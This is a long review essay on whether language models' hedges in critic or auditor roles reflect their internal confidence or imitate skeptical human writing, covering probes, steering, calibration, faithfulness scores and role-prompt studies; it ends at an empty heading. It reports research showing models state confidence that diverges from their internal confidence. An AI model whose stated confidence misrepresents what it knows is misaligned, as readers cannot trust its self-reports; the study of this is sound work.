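# Does a language model's skepticism in a critic role reflect its own uncertainty or the style of skeptical writing?

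## What would show that a hedge reflects confidence and not style?

People often begin a request to a large language model with a role prompt, which tells it to write as a certain kind of person. Users choose critic and auditor roles in the hope that the model will catch errors it would otherwise miss. In these roles the model writes more hedges, words or phrases that weaken a claim, such as "may", "probably" or "it is unclear whether". When a person hedges, readers usually assume the person is unsure. A model's hedges could instead come from the style of the human writing it was trained on, which includes many peer reviews, rebuttals and audit reports whose writers hedge partly out of convention.

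Suppose a model is given the claim that regular hand-washing reduces the spread of stomach infections. With no role prompt, it answers that the claim is true. When told to judge the same claim as a skeptical auditor, it writes that hand-washing "may" reduce the spread and that the size of the effect is "not established". The instruction may have made the model less sure, or it may have changed only the wording, and the two answers alone cannot show which. Finding out requires measuring the model's confidence by some means other than its prose, then comparing that measure with the confidence its prose expresses over many claims. No published study appears to have made this comparison for critic or auditor roles. Existing work addresses separate parts of the problem, and those parts need exact definitions before anyone can combine them.

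### How a hedge gets into the text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If "True" and "False" were the only candidates, with logits of 2.0 and 0.5, softmax would give "True" a probability of about 0.82. The program then picks either the most likely token or one at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A model produces all its text by repeating this process, called next-token prediction.

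The probability of the word "may" can rise because the training texts left the network with conflicting evidence about the matter, or because the words "skeptical auditor" appear earlier in the text and skeptical auditors often write "may". Both influences are combined in a single number, the logit of "may", so the printed word doesn't show how much each contributed. The same is true of every other influence of the model's persona, the character it presents, whether that persona comes from a role prompt, training or a direct intervention in the network.

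### How human skeptics hedge

*Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (Hyland, 2005) describes three uses of hedges in academic writing. Writers hedge to state a claim exactly as strongly as the evidence allows, as when a biologist writes that X "may cause" Y. They also hedge to protect their reputation if the claim turns out to be wrong, and to leave colleagues room to disagree. Only the first use depends directly on how much the writer knows. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (Ulmer, 2024) adds that speakers also choose such expressions out of politeness, or according to who holds power over whom and whether the other party is cooperative.

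Writers hedge for social reasons as well as from uncertainty. Hyland found an average of 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words in 56 research articles from eight disciplines, about 330,000 words in total. The rate was 20.0 in marketing and 18.5 in philosophy, against 9.6 in physics and 8.2 in electrical engineering. In three disciplines where he compared articles with university textbooks, the articles had almost three times as many hedges. Some of that gap reflects real uncertainty, since articles put forward new claims and textbooks collect accepted ones. But part of it comes from the readers, because article writers have to win over experts who could refute them and textbook writers don't. Style can also reduce hedging. A sociologist Hyland interviewed wanted a strong, committed voice "even when I'm uncertain". According to *Writing without conviction?*, a study of hedging in science articles, hedging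 "confirms the individual's professional persona". If so, a model that reproduces the persona of a careful scientist will tend to reproduce the hedges too.

Conventions for softening criticism can differ between genres. In *Managing evaluation*, Zou and Hyland (2020) marked every negative judgement in 36 sociology book reviews and 270 comments on academic blog posts. Book reviewers softened 76 percent of their criticisms, and hedges made up 40 percent of the softening devices. Blog commenters softened 66 percent, more often with phrases such as "I think" than with hedges, so it matters which kind of skeptic a role prompt requests. It also matters what a hedge modifies. One reviewer wrote, "Arguably, the book's subtitle is somewhat misleading." Both hedges weaken the complaint, but a program that only counts hedges would score them as extra doubt about the book.

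Accountants have gone furthest in fixing their wording. The International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Review Engagements 2400 (Revised)* covers reviews of financial statements, which involve substantially less work than a full audit. Unless the law requires otherwise, an accountant who finds nothing wrong must write that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the statements are faulty, whether the accountant is almost certain or barely satisfied. If the accountant finds errors that are both material and pervasive, the standard prescribes the direct statement that the accounts "do not present fairly" the company's position. The most roundabout phrase therefore goes with the clean result. The wording still depends partly on evidence, because the accountant's findings decide which fixed phrase applies. A model could therefore learn from such reports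 both a style and some rules about when to use it.

### Reading and changing the state of the network

Between the input and the logits, a token passes through a stack of layers. The network keeps a running vector of activations for each token, often several thousand numbers long, and each layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it:

x_next = x + f(x)

Here x is the vector before the layer and f(x) is what the layer adds (in practice f also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens). Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. The logits come from its final state, so anything that influences the next word, such as conflicting evidence about hand-washing or the word "auditor" forty tokens back, must first change the residual stream.

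A linear probe is a simple way to look for such marks. A researcher saves the vector x for many inputs, labels each input with some property, and fits a weighted sum of the vector's entries to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on inputs it was not fitted on, the activations contain information about the property. This does not prove that later layers use the information to produce text. A probe might detect doubt about a claim in the residual stream even though the hedges in the answer have another source.

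Steering can test whether a direction in a model's activations causes hedging. While the model runs, the researcher changes the residual stream from x to x + α·v, where v is a vector and α sets its strength, and observes the output. A common choice for v is the average activation on hedged answers minus the average on unhedged ones. If adding v makes the model hedge, that direction can cause hedging. The result still needs careful interpretation, because a large α can push the activations into states that no ordinary prompt produces, and a vector built from hedged answers may capture skeptical style as easily as uncertainty.

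### Calibration and faithfulness

Stated confidence is the confidence expressed in a model's output, through hedges or a number. Internal confidence is the model's confidence as measured by something other than its own report. Either can be right or wrong about the world, and the two can differ.

Calibration concerns the world. It is agreement between confidence and how often the answers are right: of all the answers with a confidence of 0.7, about 70 percent should be correct. The usual score, expected calibration error, sorts n answers into bins B_1 to B_M by confidence and averages the gap in each bin between accuracy and mean confidence:

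ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes faithfulness as agreement between a model's stated confidence and its internal confidence, whether or not the model is right. A model that is sure of a wrong date and states it without hedging is faithful, but if it does this often, it is also badly calibrated.

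The distinction matters for auditors because calibration is easy to achieve. Yona and colleagues give the example of a system that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60 percent of the time. Its calibration error is zero, but its scores don't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. The same would be true of a model in an auditor role that wrote "probably true" after every claim, if the share of true claims matched what "probably" implies. Such a system lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers commonly measure discrimination as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A system that always reports 0.6 has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

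A critic's sensitivity is how well its doubts separate wrong claims from right ones. Its criterion is how much evidence of error it needs before it voices doubt. A role prompt could lower the criterion without changing sensitivity, and the user would then get many more doubts from a critic that is no better at telling wrong claims from right ones.

### Four measures of internal confidence

For questions with a fixed list of answers, the simplest measure is the probability of the chosen option. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, took the logits of the option tokens, applied softmax to those alone, and read off the probability of option k, the one the model picked:

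c_option = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), with j running over the options only

Token probabilities can be read from a single run of the network, but this requires access to the logits, which commercial services usually hide, as Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. There is also no one obvious way to summarize the probabilities when an answer is longer than one token. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses six signals from the output distribution, alongside a probe and a flag for hedging language. One of the six, the margin between the two most likely tokens, can be large even when the probabilities over the whole vocabulary are moderately spread out, so the signals may indicate different levels of confidence in the same answer.

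Agreement among samples works for free text. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, put the same question to the model K more times and had a second model check whether each new response contradicts a given sentence s from the original answer:

c_agree(s) = 1 − (number of responses that contradict s) / K

A sentence that none of the new responses contradicts gets a confidence of 1.

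Semantic entropy also starts from repeated samples, but it describes the question as a whole. A program groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "Vienna" and "it was signed in Vienna" land in one group, and computes how widely the answers spread over the groups:

H = −Σ_c p_c · ln p_c

Here p_c is the share of answers with meaning c. Take ten answers to a question about where two states signed a minor treaty. Seven name Vienna, two name Prague and one names Trieste. Then

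H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is the natural one. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and an even split over three meanings would give ln 3, about 1.10. A higher value means the model is less sure. Unlike agreement, semantic entropy doesn't depend on which answer the model printed. If the printed answer is Vienna, three of the same ten samples contradict it and its agreement score is 0.7. If the printed answer is Trieste, the score is 0.1. The semantic entropy is 0.80 in both cases. The measure is coarse when there are few samples. With five answers and simple counts, the smallest value above zero is 0.50 nats. Zhang and colleagues, who drew five samples per question, weighted each meaning by the probabilities of the sampled sentences instead of by counts. This makes the scale finer,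 but the measure then depends on the model's token probabilities again.

The last measure is a correctness probe, a linear probe whose label is whether the model's answer was right:

c_probe = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + d)))

The vector x is taken from the residual stream, for instance at the final token of the answer. The weights w and the constant d are fitted on a few thousand questions with known answers. The output lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Since the probe needs only a saved vector, it can be applied at any point in a text, including just before the model writes a hedge.

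None of these signals has been shown to capture what the model really believes. Zhang and colleagues decline to treat the softmax probability as the model's true uncertainty because such probabilities are often miscalibrated, and they say that semantic entropy depends on choices about sampling and grouping. Agreement among samples is high for any misconception the model repeats consistently. A correctness probe learns from labels supplied by people, so it may pick up which topics are generally hard and have little to do with how the model arrived at a particular answer. Yona and colleagues cite the poor generalization of truthfulness probes as one sign that a model's activations often lack the information needed to tell truth from error. In the studies they review, confidence signals mostly reach an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79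 over 30 combinations of model and task. These figures measure how well the signals separate right answers from wrong ones. They don't directly measure faithfulness, but they do show that the signals are only loosely tied to correctness.

A model may be unsure because the question is ambiguous, because it lacks the relevant fact, or because it is uncertain what sort of answer the user wants. A single number doesn't distinguish between these cases. It is also unclear whether a network trained to predict text must contain one quantity that could be called belief. A careful study will therefore report which measure it used, and its results are more credible when measures with different weaknesses agree.

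A role prompt can also inflate the agreement score between samples. A sentence saying that hand-washing "may" reduce infections is hard to contradict, because "may" is compatible with nearly any result. If the auditor role fills every sample with such wording, the score can rise while the model's understanding of the question stays the same or gets worse. Removing the hedges before comparing the samples, or asking for only a verdict, avoids this problem.

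### Four accounts of the auditor's extra hedges

On the tracking account, the auditor's hedges follow the model's internal uncertainty. The model was already uncertain about the claim, but its ordinary responses didn't show it, and the role prompt removes whatever suppressed it. If this is right, the extra hedges should fall mainly on claims where the internal measures show low confidence.

According to the register account, the extra hedges follow the habits of skeptical writing. The model would hedge even a claim on which its samples never disagree, either because a human skeptic would hedge that type of claim or simply because skeptical texts tend to contain hedges. Yona and colleagues warn that any model trained to express uncertainty may learn to sound uncertain without matching its hedges to its confidence.

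The role may, however, change the model's confidence as well as its wording. The role prompt is part of the input to every later step, so it can alter both how the model reaches its verdict and how it words it. With "auditor" in the context, the model may count small samples and rival explanations more heavily against a claim, and its answers about hand-washing may become more varied. On this changed-confidence account, the hedges accurately reflect the model's confidence in the role, which differs from its confidence without the role. The account leaves open whether the role improves calibration.

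The character account separates what the model represents about the claim from what a skeptical auditor would think of it. A novelist who knows who the murderer is can write a detective who suspects the wrong man, and the detective's doubts are not evidence that the novelist shares them. Similarly, the model might keep a firm estimate that hand-washing works while writing the doubts of an auditor who has not seen the trials. The character account resembles the register account, but it makes a claim about content. If the role prompt says the auditor has read every trial on hand-washing, the character account predicts fewer hedges on that topic, even where the skeptical tone stays the same.

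These accounts can all be partly true of one model, and in different proportions for different roles.

### An equation for hedging

A simple equation helps to keep the accounts apart. It is a device for sorting evidence and comes from no published study:

h = a + b·u + g·s

Here h is the amount of hedging on a claim, from 0 for a flat statement to 1 for complete doubt. The variable u is the model's internal uncertainty about the claim, which could be one minus any of the confidence scores above, or semantic entropy on a suitable scale. The variable s is how much human skeptics hedge that kind of claim. It has to be measured from people, for instance from a collection of real reviews or a panel of human auditors who judge the same claims. The values of a, b and g depend on the role. The intercept a is the hedging applied equally to every claim, b is how steeply hedging rises with the model's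 own uncertainty, and g is how closely hedging follows human practice. A researcher would fit all three by regression over several hundred claims, once without the role and once with it.

Tao and colleagues provide a way to get h from words. They had people rate from 0 to 100 how confident various hedged sentences sound, then trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its mean squared error was about 51, so a typical miss was around 7 points. GPT-5, prompted to give such scores directly, had an error of 183, or about 14 points. Each rating converts to h as 1 − rating/100. However, their sentences were answers to short factual questions. In audit prose, someone has to separate hedges on the claim from hedges on the criticism, as the book reviews showed. Human ratings also may not match the model's confidence. Liu and Cohan raise the possibility that a model uses "perhaps" in its own consistent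 way, even for things it is sure of. The word would then still be informative to anyone who knew the model's usage.

| Account | a under the role | b under the role | g under the role | u under the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | little change | clearly positive, and higher than without the role | near zero | unchanged |
| Register | rises if hedges go on everything | no rise, perhaps a fall | rises if hedges go where human skeptics put them | unchanged |
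| Changed confidence | little change | positive, about as without the role | little change | changes, and on average rises |
| Character | may rise | falls where the character's doubts differ from the model's | rises if the character resembles the skeptics behind s | unchanged for the model's own estimate |

Even with no role, b is low, meaning that hedges track internal confidence only weakly. A critic role would therefore have to strengthen this link for its hedges to be faithful. A rise in a alone would not do that, because it makes every claim sound more doubtful by the same amount. A reader who knew this could subtract that amount and have only the information that the plain model's hedges already gave.

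Suppose that for the plain model a = 0.05, b = 0.5 and g = 0.1, and that the hand-washing claim has u = 0.04 and s = 0.5. Then h is 0.12, so the model states the claim with almost no hedging. Under the auditor role, h is 0.50. Raising a to 0.43, g to 0.86 or u to 0.80 would each be enough to produce that increase. Changing b alone would require raising it to 10, which would push h past the top of the scale for every mildly uncertain claim. One heavy hedge on a claim with low u is therefore evidence against the tracking account, but not against the others. Measuring u again with the role in place tests whether the model's confidence changed, and distinguishing a change in a from a change in g requires claims with other values of s.

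The character account fits the equation worst because the equation has no term for the imagined auditor's uncertainty. If that auditor doubts what real auditors doubt, the regression will assign the effect to g, and the result will look the same as under the register account. The character's uncertainty can also look like a change in the model's own confidence, because samples drawn under the role are the character's answers and will vary if the character is uncertain. A correctness probe trained without the role may do better than sampling, but a researcher would have to check that it still works on activations produced under the role.

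### Why internal uncertainty and human habit are hard to separate

People hedge most where the facts are uncertain. Hyland's "may cause", for example, marks a cause that nobody has proved. A model learns both facts and hedging from the same writing. Where the evidence is mixed, the training texts disagree, which raises u, and use cautious wording, which raises s. The two will therefore correlate over almost any natural collection of claims. Yona and colleagues mention a shortcut of this sort, a rule to hedge whenever the prompt contains a rare name. A model that followed this rule would look fairly faithful without consulting its internal state, because models tend to lack facts about rare names.

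Such correlation makes the estimates unstable. If u and s correlate at 0.9, the standard error of b is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were unrelated, and a study needs more than five times as many claims to reach the same precision. The useful claims are those where the model is uncertain but writing on the topic rarely hedges, or the reverse. For example, reference books state the year a small town opened its first railway station without hedging, but the model may well not know it. Hand-washing is an example of the reverse if the model gives the same verdict in every sample while public-health articles use "may" and "appears to". The tracking account predicts that the auditor will hedge the railway date and not the hand-washing claim, while the register account predicts the opposite.

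Noise in the measure of u creates a bias that is easier to miss. Ten samples that split seven to three give an agreement score of 0.7 with a standard error of about 0.14, so any practical estimate of u is noisy. Suppose hedges depend only on true uncertainty, with b = 1 and g = 0, on scales where true u and s each have a standard deviation of one. Let true u and s correlate at 0.8, and let noise account for 30 percent of the variance in measured u. An ordinary regression over a large set of claims then returns b ≈ 0.46 and g ≈ 0.43. It attributes nearly half of the effect to human habit, which has no effect in this example, because the human ratings pick up the part of true u that the noisy measure misses. Reading a positive g as proof of imitation therefore requires knowing how reliable the measure of u is, and taking more samples per claim may help as much as adding claims.

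## Do a model's hedges track its confidence when no role is assigned?

To judge how a role prompt changes a model's hedging, we need to know how the model hedges without it. Researchers have studied hedging without a role much more closely than hedging in a role, mostly using short factual questions. The usual scoring method comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* by Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), who found that the models they tested didn't hedge at all unless prompted to.

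### Decisiveness and the cMFG score

The score starts from decisiveness, the probability a reader would give to a claim with only the wording to go on. "She was born in 1961" has a decisiveness near 1, and "I think she was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" has a much lower one. A second language model assigned the values, which broadly agreed with a survey of how people read phrases such as "highly likely". For internal confidence the researchers used agreement among samples, with 20 fresh answers per question. The faithfulness of a response with n claims is then

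F = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model writes "probably Vienna", which most people read as a probability of about 0.7, and 14 of the 20 fresh answers are compatible with Vienna. The model's confidence is also 0.7, so F is 1. If it writes "Vienna" without a hedge, F falls to 0.7. F is also 0.7 if it writes "probably Vienna" when all 20 answers agree, because an unnecessary hedge lowers F as much as a missing one.

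A plain average of F favors models that are usually sure of their answers. If a model never hedges, its average F equals its average confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten equal-width bins by internal confidence, average F within each bin, and then average across the bins. They call this conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that never hedges scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin and 0.95 in the highest, so its cMFG is 0.5.

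The 2024 study tested five models from Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT families on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and works, and Natural Questions, which consists of real users' queries. With a plain instruction to answer, the models' cMFG scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57, although even the most consistent model averaged a confidence of only about 0.8 on PopQA. Adding an instruction to hedge uncertain answers produced scores between 0.51 and 0.70. The highest score was Gemini Ultra's on PopQA, but adding four worked examples to the prompt lowered it to 0.53. The same examples raised GPT-4's score from 0.58 to 0.63.

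Asking for hedges sometimes changed the answer too. One model named Harold Pinter as the screenwriter of *The Dress*, but when asked for hedges, it wrote that the screenwriter was "probably Alex van Warmerdam". Comparing hedges between two prompts can therefore mean comparing different claims, unless the researcher supplies the claim, as people usually do when they ask a model to act as an auditor.

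### What a score above 0.5 means

Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the baseline for hedging that ignores confidence, whether the model always answers flatly or picks its level of decisiveness at random. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes the scale in the same way, with 1 for perfect agreement, 0.5 for no relation and 0 for hedging that runs backwards. The arithmetic doesn't quite support this reading. If a model gives every claim the same decisiveness d, and all the confidence bins contain answers, then

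cMFG = 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2

This score is 0.5 for d = 1, as expected, 0.71 for d = 0.7, and 0.75 for d = 0.5. A model that put "probably" in front of every answer would therefore beat the best score in the 2024 study, even though its hedges would not show which answers it was sure of. Choosing d evenly at random between 0 and 1 gives 0.67. Hedging more when confidence is higher, with d equal to one minus the confidence, gives 0.5, the same as never hedging.

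A cMFG score near 0.5 still shows that the wording matches the model's confidence poorly, but a higher score may only show that the model hedges more. A critic role that adds the same amount of doubt to every claim, raising the intercept a without changing b, can raise cMFG substantially. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (Yona et al., 2026) reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for current leading models. It concludes that their expressed uncertainty is only weakly aligned with their internal uncertainty, but the scores alone are also compatible with no alignment.

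The 2024 study's plots of individual answers are more informative. They show a weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence for two of the best-scoring combinations of model, prompt and question set. The models hedged on some answers that they gave consistently, and didn't hedge on some that they often contradicted.

### Could a model have its own code?

cMFG measures decisiveness by how people read hedging words, so it would not detect a model that hedges consistently but in its own way. For example, a model might write "perhaps" when nine in ten of its samples agreed and "probably" when only six in ten did. Someone who knew this pattern could infer the model's confidence from its hedges, but the model would still score as unfaithful.

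Liu and Cohan looked for a code of this kind. They define the marker internal confidence of a hedge E as the model's average confidence in the sentences where it uses E during a given task:

MIC(E) = (1/S) Σ conf(s), summed over the S sentences that contain E

The word's meaning comes entirely from how the model uses it, without any human ratings. The researchers computed these values for 13 models, including GPT-5, several Gemini models and the open Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, on 11 datasets ranging from obscure trivia to school science. They also counted the absence of a hedge as a marker.

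If a model uses each hedge for a consistent level of confidence, the confidence values learned for its hedges on some questions should predict its confidence on others. Within one task they did so fairly well, with an average error between 0.08 and 0.16 across models and 0.11 for GPT-5. When the values came from a different task, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, and to 0.26 for GPT-5. With an error of 0.26, a hedge that matched a confidence of 0.8 in one task could easily accompany answers with a confidence of 0.54 in another.

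The values for Qwen3-32B, one of the open models, show how this happens:

| Hedge | PopQA (obscure facts) | SimpleQA (hard facts) | SelfAware (some unanswerable questions) | HaluEval (spotting false answers) | SciQ (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

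Most of the variation in the table is between tasks, and in several columns the four words are nearly interchangeable. "Possibly" on SelfAware goes with much higher confidence than "probably" on PopQA. The low error within a task is therefore less impressive, because guessing 0.9 every time on SelfAware, whatever the hedge, would be close to right. HaluEval is an exception, with a clear drop in confidence from "probably" to "possibly". It is also the task most like auditing, since the model has to decide whether someone else's answer contains a false claim, but one model on one dataset is weak evidence that judging claims improves hedging.

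Liu and Cohan measured how much the values vary within a task by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. This ratio was between 0.08 and 0.29 for every model, although confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1.

The order of the markers appears more stable across tasks than their values, but much of that stability comes from including unhedged sentences in the rankings. With those sentences included, GPT-5's rankings on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.83, and 11 of the 13 models reached at least 0.68. When the researchers removed them, the correlation fell in 11 models. GPT-5's fell to 0.33 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.76 to 0.03, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.68 to 0.80. For most models, then, the presence of a hedge carries some information that holds across tasks, but the choice of hedge carries much less.

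This largely answers the objection that models may use "perhaps" consistently in their own way. A model's hedges could still have a different consistent meaning in each task, but readers would have to relearn them every time the subject changed. The evidence is weakened by measuring internal confidence as agreement among samples, because heavily hedged sentences are hard to contradict. Qwen3-32B wrote, "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia," and received a confidence of 1.00. Either the hedge was unnecessary, or the other samples were too vague to conflict with it. The study also limited answers to three sentences with one hedge each, whereas a written audit may put several hedges in a sentence.

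The condition without a role also had a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question. It told the model to convey its uncertainty by "precisely hedging" the answer. A fair test of an auditor prompt therefore compares it with a prompt that asks the model to hedge but assigns no role. If the comparison prompt did neither, we would credit the auditor role with hedges that a simple request could have produced.

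Liu and Cohan also tried a second system prompt on four models, differing only in an opening sentence that describes the model as an agent with "high metacognitive sensitivity" and excellent awareness of its own confidence. This is a small role prompt, though not a critic's. In all four models the hedges became harder to tell apart by internal confidence. The relative spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.17 to 0.12 in Qwen3-32B, and the error within tasks rose by 0.01 to 0.04. MetaFaith, an earlier study of such prompts, had found that they improve faithfulness as human readers would judge it. These results could both be true if the prompt moves the model's wording toward the middle of the human scale, which alone would raise cMFG, without tying it more closely to each answer. Liu and Cohan did not test this explanation.

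### Confidence as a number

Asking a model for a number avoids having to interpret its hedges. Zhang and colleagues had 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answer questions from ten tasks and rate each answer from 0 to 10. In the eight tasks with fixed options, they compared the rating with the probability of the chosen option. The average correlation over individual questions was 0.135, so the two measures shared less than 2 percent of their variance.

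The figure is much higher, 0.48, when the ratings and probabilities are first averaged for each combination of model, task and prompt, largely because some models have higher values on both measures. The higher figure doesn't help a user decide which of one model's answers to check.

Part of the weakness comes from bunched ratings. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, half of them wrong, and rates 50 of the wrong answers 8 and all the other answers 10. Although it never lowers its rating by mistake, its AUROC is only 0.55, because the other 450 wrong answers have the same rating as all the right ones. The network may contain plenty of information about those 450, but a rating that hardly varies cannot convey it. Bunching in either the ratings or the internal measure of confidence also weakens the correlation between them. Small models without instruction tuning often reported 8 or 10 regardless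 of the question, while the larger instruction-tuned models often had option probabilities close to 1.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7 percent of 1,000 trivia questions, although it got only 57 percent of them right. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of its first-token probabilities and 0.837 for a linear probe of a middle layer. These figures concern correctness, not faithfulness, but they show that the network held information that its stated confidence left out.

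Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel because many different internal states come out as the same score. In their regressions, models with more widely spread ratings also had ratings that correlated better with option probability, but the gap between rating and probability was larger. A model's ratings can therefore rank its answers better and still misstate how sure it is of each one. These are correlations across models and tasks, so they don't show that forcing a model to spread out its ratings would help. A prompt can change the spread, however. When the prompt contained two identical example ratings, the models' own ratings bunched together and tracked internal confidence less well. Remarks of praise or criticism also shifted the ratings.

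In the two tasks with free answers, the correlation between hedging and semantic entropy varied widely. For instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on TriviaQA and from −0.02 to 0.25 on CoQA, where the model answers a series of questions about a passage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the correlations are higher on TriviaQA because trivia questions have clearer answers. An auditor usually works from a supplied document, as in CoQA, so the lower correlations may be the better baseline for an audit.

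### What training does to stated confidence

Most people use models that have been through instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good responses. Before this tuning, a base model has only learned to predict text. According to Yona and colleagues, base models rarely express doubt because most of the text they learn from is written in an authoritative tone. So a tuned model's hedging comes partly from what its developers rewarded.

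Tuning tends to make models sound surer without making their confidence more accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.287 in tuned models and 0.191 in base models. Its correlation with option probability was slightly higher after tuning (0.172 against 0.118), but the difference could be due to chance. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared base and tuned versions of the same models on three reasoning benchmarks and found that tuning raised confidence without a matching gain in accuracy. It also compared how varied the wording of the models' explanations was, using only questions where both versions chose the same answer and matching the explanations for length. Tuning changed the wording in different ways in different models, and these changes didn't consistently follow the changes in uncertainty, so style is a poor guide to confidence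 even when training alters both.

If tuning only suppresses the expression of doubt, a prompt might bring it back, as in the tracking account of the auditor's hedges. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some support for this. The study raised and lowered the stated confidence of tuned models with steering vectors taken from the corresponding base models. The vectors worked in all three families tested, so tuning had not erased the direction they use. But that direction controls the confidence a model states, and the study found it to be nearly independent of the direction that tracks whether the model's answer is right. The link is also weak in base models, judging by their correlation of 0.118, so a role that only undid the effects of tuning would not make a model's hedges very informative.

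Training a model to reason at length before it answers doesn't solve the problem either. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scored individual reasoning steps from seven models on five datasets of varying difficulty. In matched pairs of models, reasoning training by itself did not improve faithfulness, and prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly didn't help the reasoning models. The study used a variant of cMFG that averages only over the range of confidence a model shows, so its scores, mostly between 0.65 and 0.80, can't be compared with the earlier scores of 0.5 to 0.7. For example, a model whose confidence never falls below 0.7 can score about 0.85 on the variant without ever hedging.

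The scores also depended on how the researchers measured internal confidence. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote less decisively on a set of expert questions than on olympiad mathematics. Its average decisiveness fell from 0.75 to 0.55, and its accuracy fell from 87 to 11 percent. Its confidence fell by a similar amount, from 0.80 to 0.61, when measured from token probabilities, so the extra hedging was about right by this measure. A second measure, which also uses the model's hidden states and carries confidence over from earlier steps, showed a drop only from 0.89 to 0.82, which would make most of the extra hedging unnecessary.

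### What a role has to work with

With no role assigned, a model's hedges are weakly related to its confidence, so a role could either strengthen that relation or eliminate it. In an invented example, a model judges 100 claims, and its samples disagree on 40 of them. With no role, it hedges 20 claims, 14 of which are among the 40. Its samples therefore disagree on 70 percent of the claims it hedges and about 33 percent of the rest, so a hedge gives the reader some evidence that the model is unsure.

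If an auditor role makes the model hedge all 100 claims, the chance that it is unsure about a hedged claim is 40 percent, the same as for a claim picked at random. The model could still vary the strength of its hedges, but for most of the models that Liu and Cohan tested, differences between one hedge and another were much less stable across tasks than the difference between a hedge and none. If the role instead added hedges to 22 more of the uncertain claims and only 4 of the others, the share of claims the model is unsure about would rise to 78 percent among hedged claims and fall to 7 percent among unhedged ones. Either role would more than double the number of hedges the user sees.

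## How does an assigned role change the confidence a model states?

Experiments on roles and stated confidence have mostly used characters other than critics, such as experts, laypeople and shy assistants. In these experiments, a few words in the prompt often raise or lower the confidence a model states without changing its accuracy much. We would expect this if a role changed only the style of an answer, but most of the experiments don't rule out other explanations.

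### Experts, laypeople and demographic characters

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The high school and college questions came from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. The hardest came from GPQA, a set written by people who have a PhD or are working toward one. The researchers followed the design of a psychology experiment on how well people judge their own quiz scores. In one prompt, they gave the model ten questions and asked only for the answers. In a separate prompt, they gave it the same questions and asked only how many it could answer correctly.

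Like assigning a role, asking a model for its confidence separately from its answer can lower the confidence it states while leaving its accuracy nearly the same. On 100 hard factual questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o with no assigned role had an average confidence of 87 percent when it gave its answer and confidence together, and 25 percent when it estimated its score without answering. Its accuracy was 31 percent in the first case and 36 percent in the second.

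Xu and colleagues then repeated the test with three roles: an expert in the subject, a layman and a randomly chosen person. They compared each role with the model's estimate for itself:

O = (conf_role − acc_role) − (conf_self − acc_self)

A positive O means that confidence exceeds accuracy by more in the role than without it. For all three models, O was positive for the expert and negative for the layman. For the random person, O was also negative for GPT-4o and Llama but closer to zero for Claude. Accuracy was similar in every role, so the differences in O came almost entirely from confidence. The study presents these results in charts without a table of values, so its firmest finding is the direction of each effect.

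Another experiment described the character by race, gender and age. Llama and Claude underestimated their scores for every group, and gave lower estimates for women than for men, and for people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than for those in between. GPT-4o's estimates hardly varied. The findings on race are harder to use because the paper's introduction describes Asian characters as more confident than others, while its results section reports them as especially underconfident in Llama and Claude.

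### Whose score is the model estimating?

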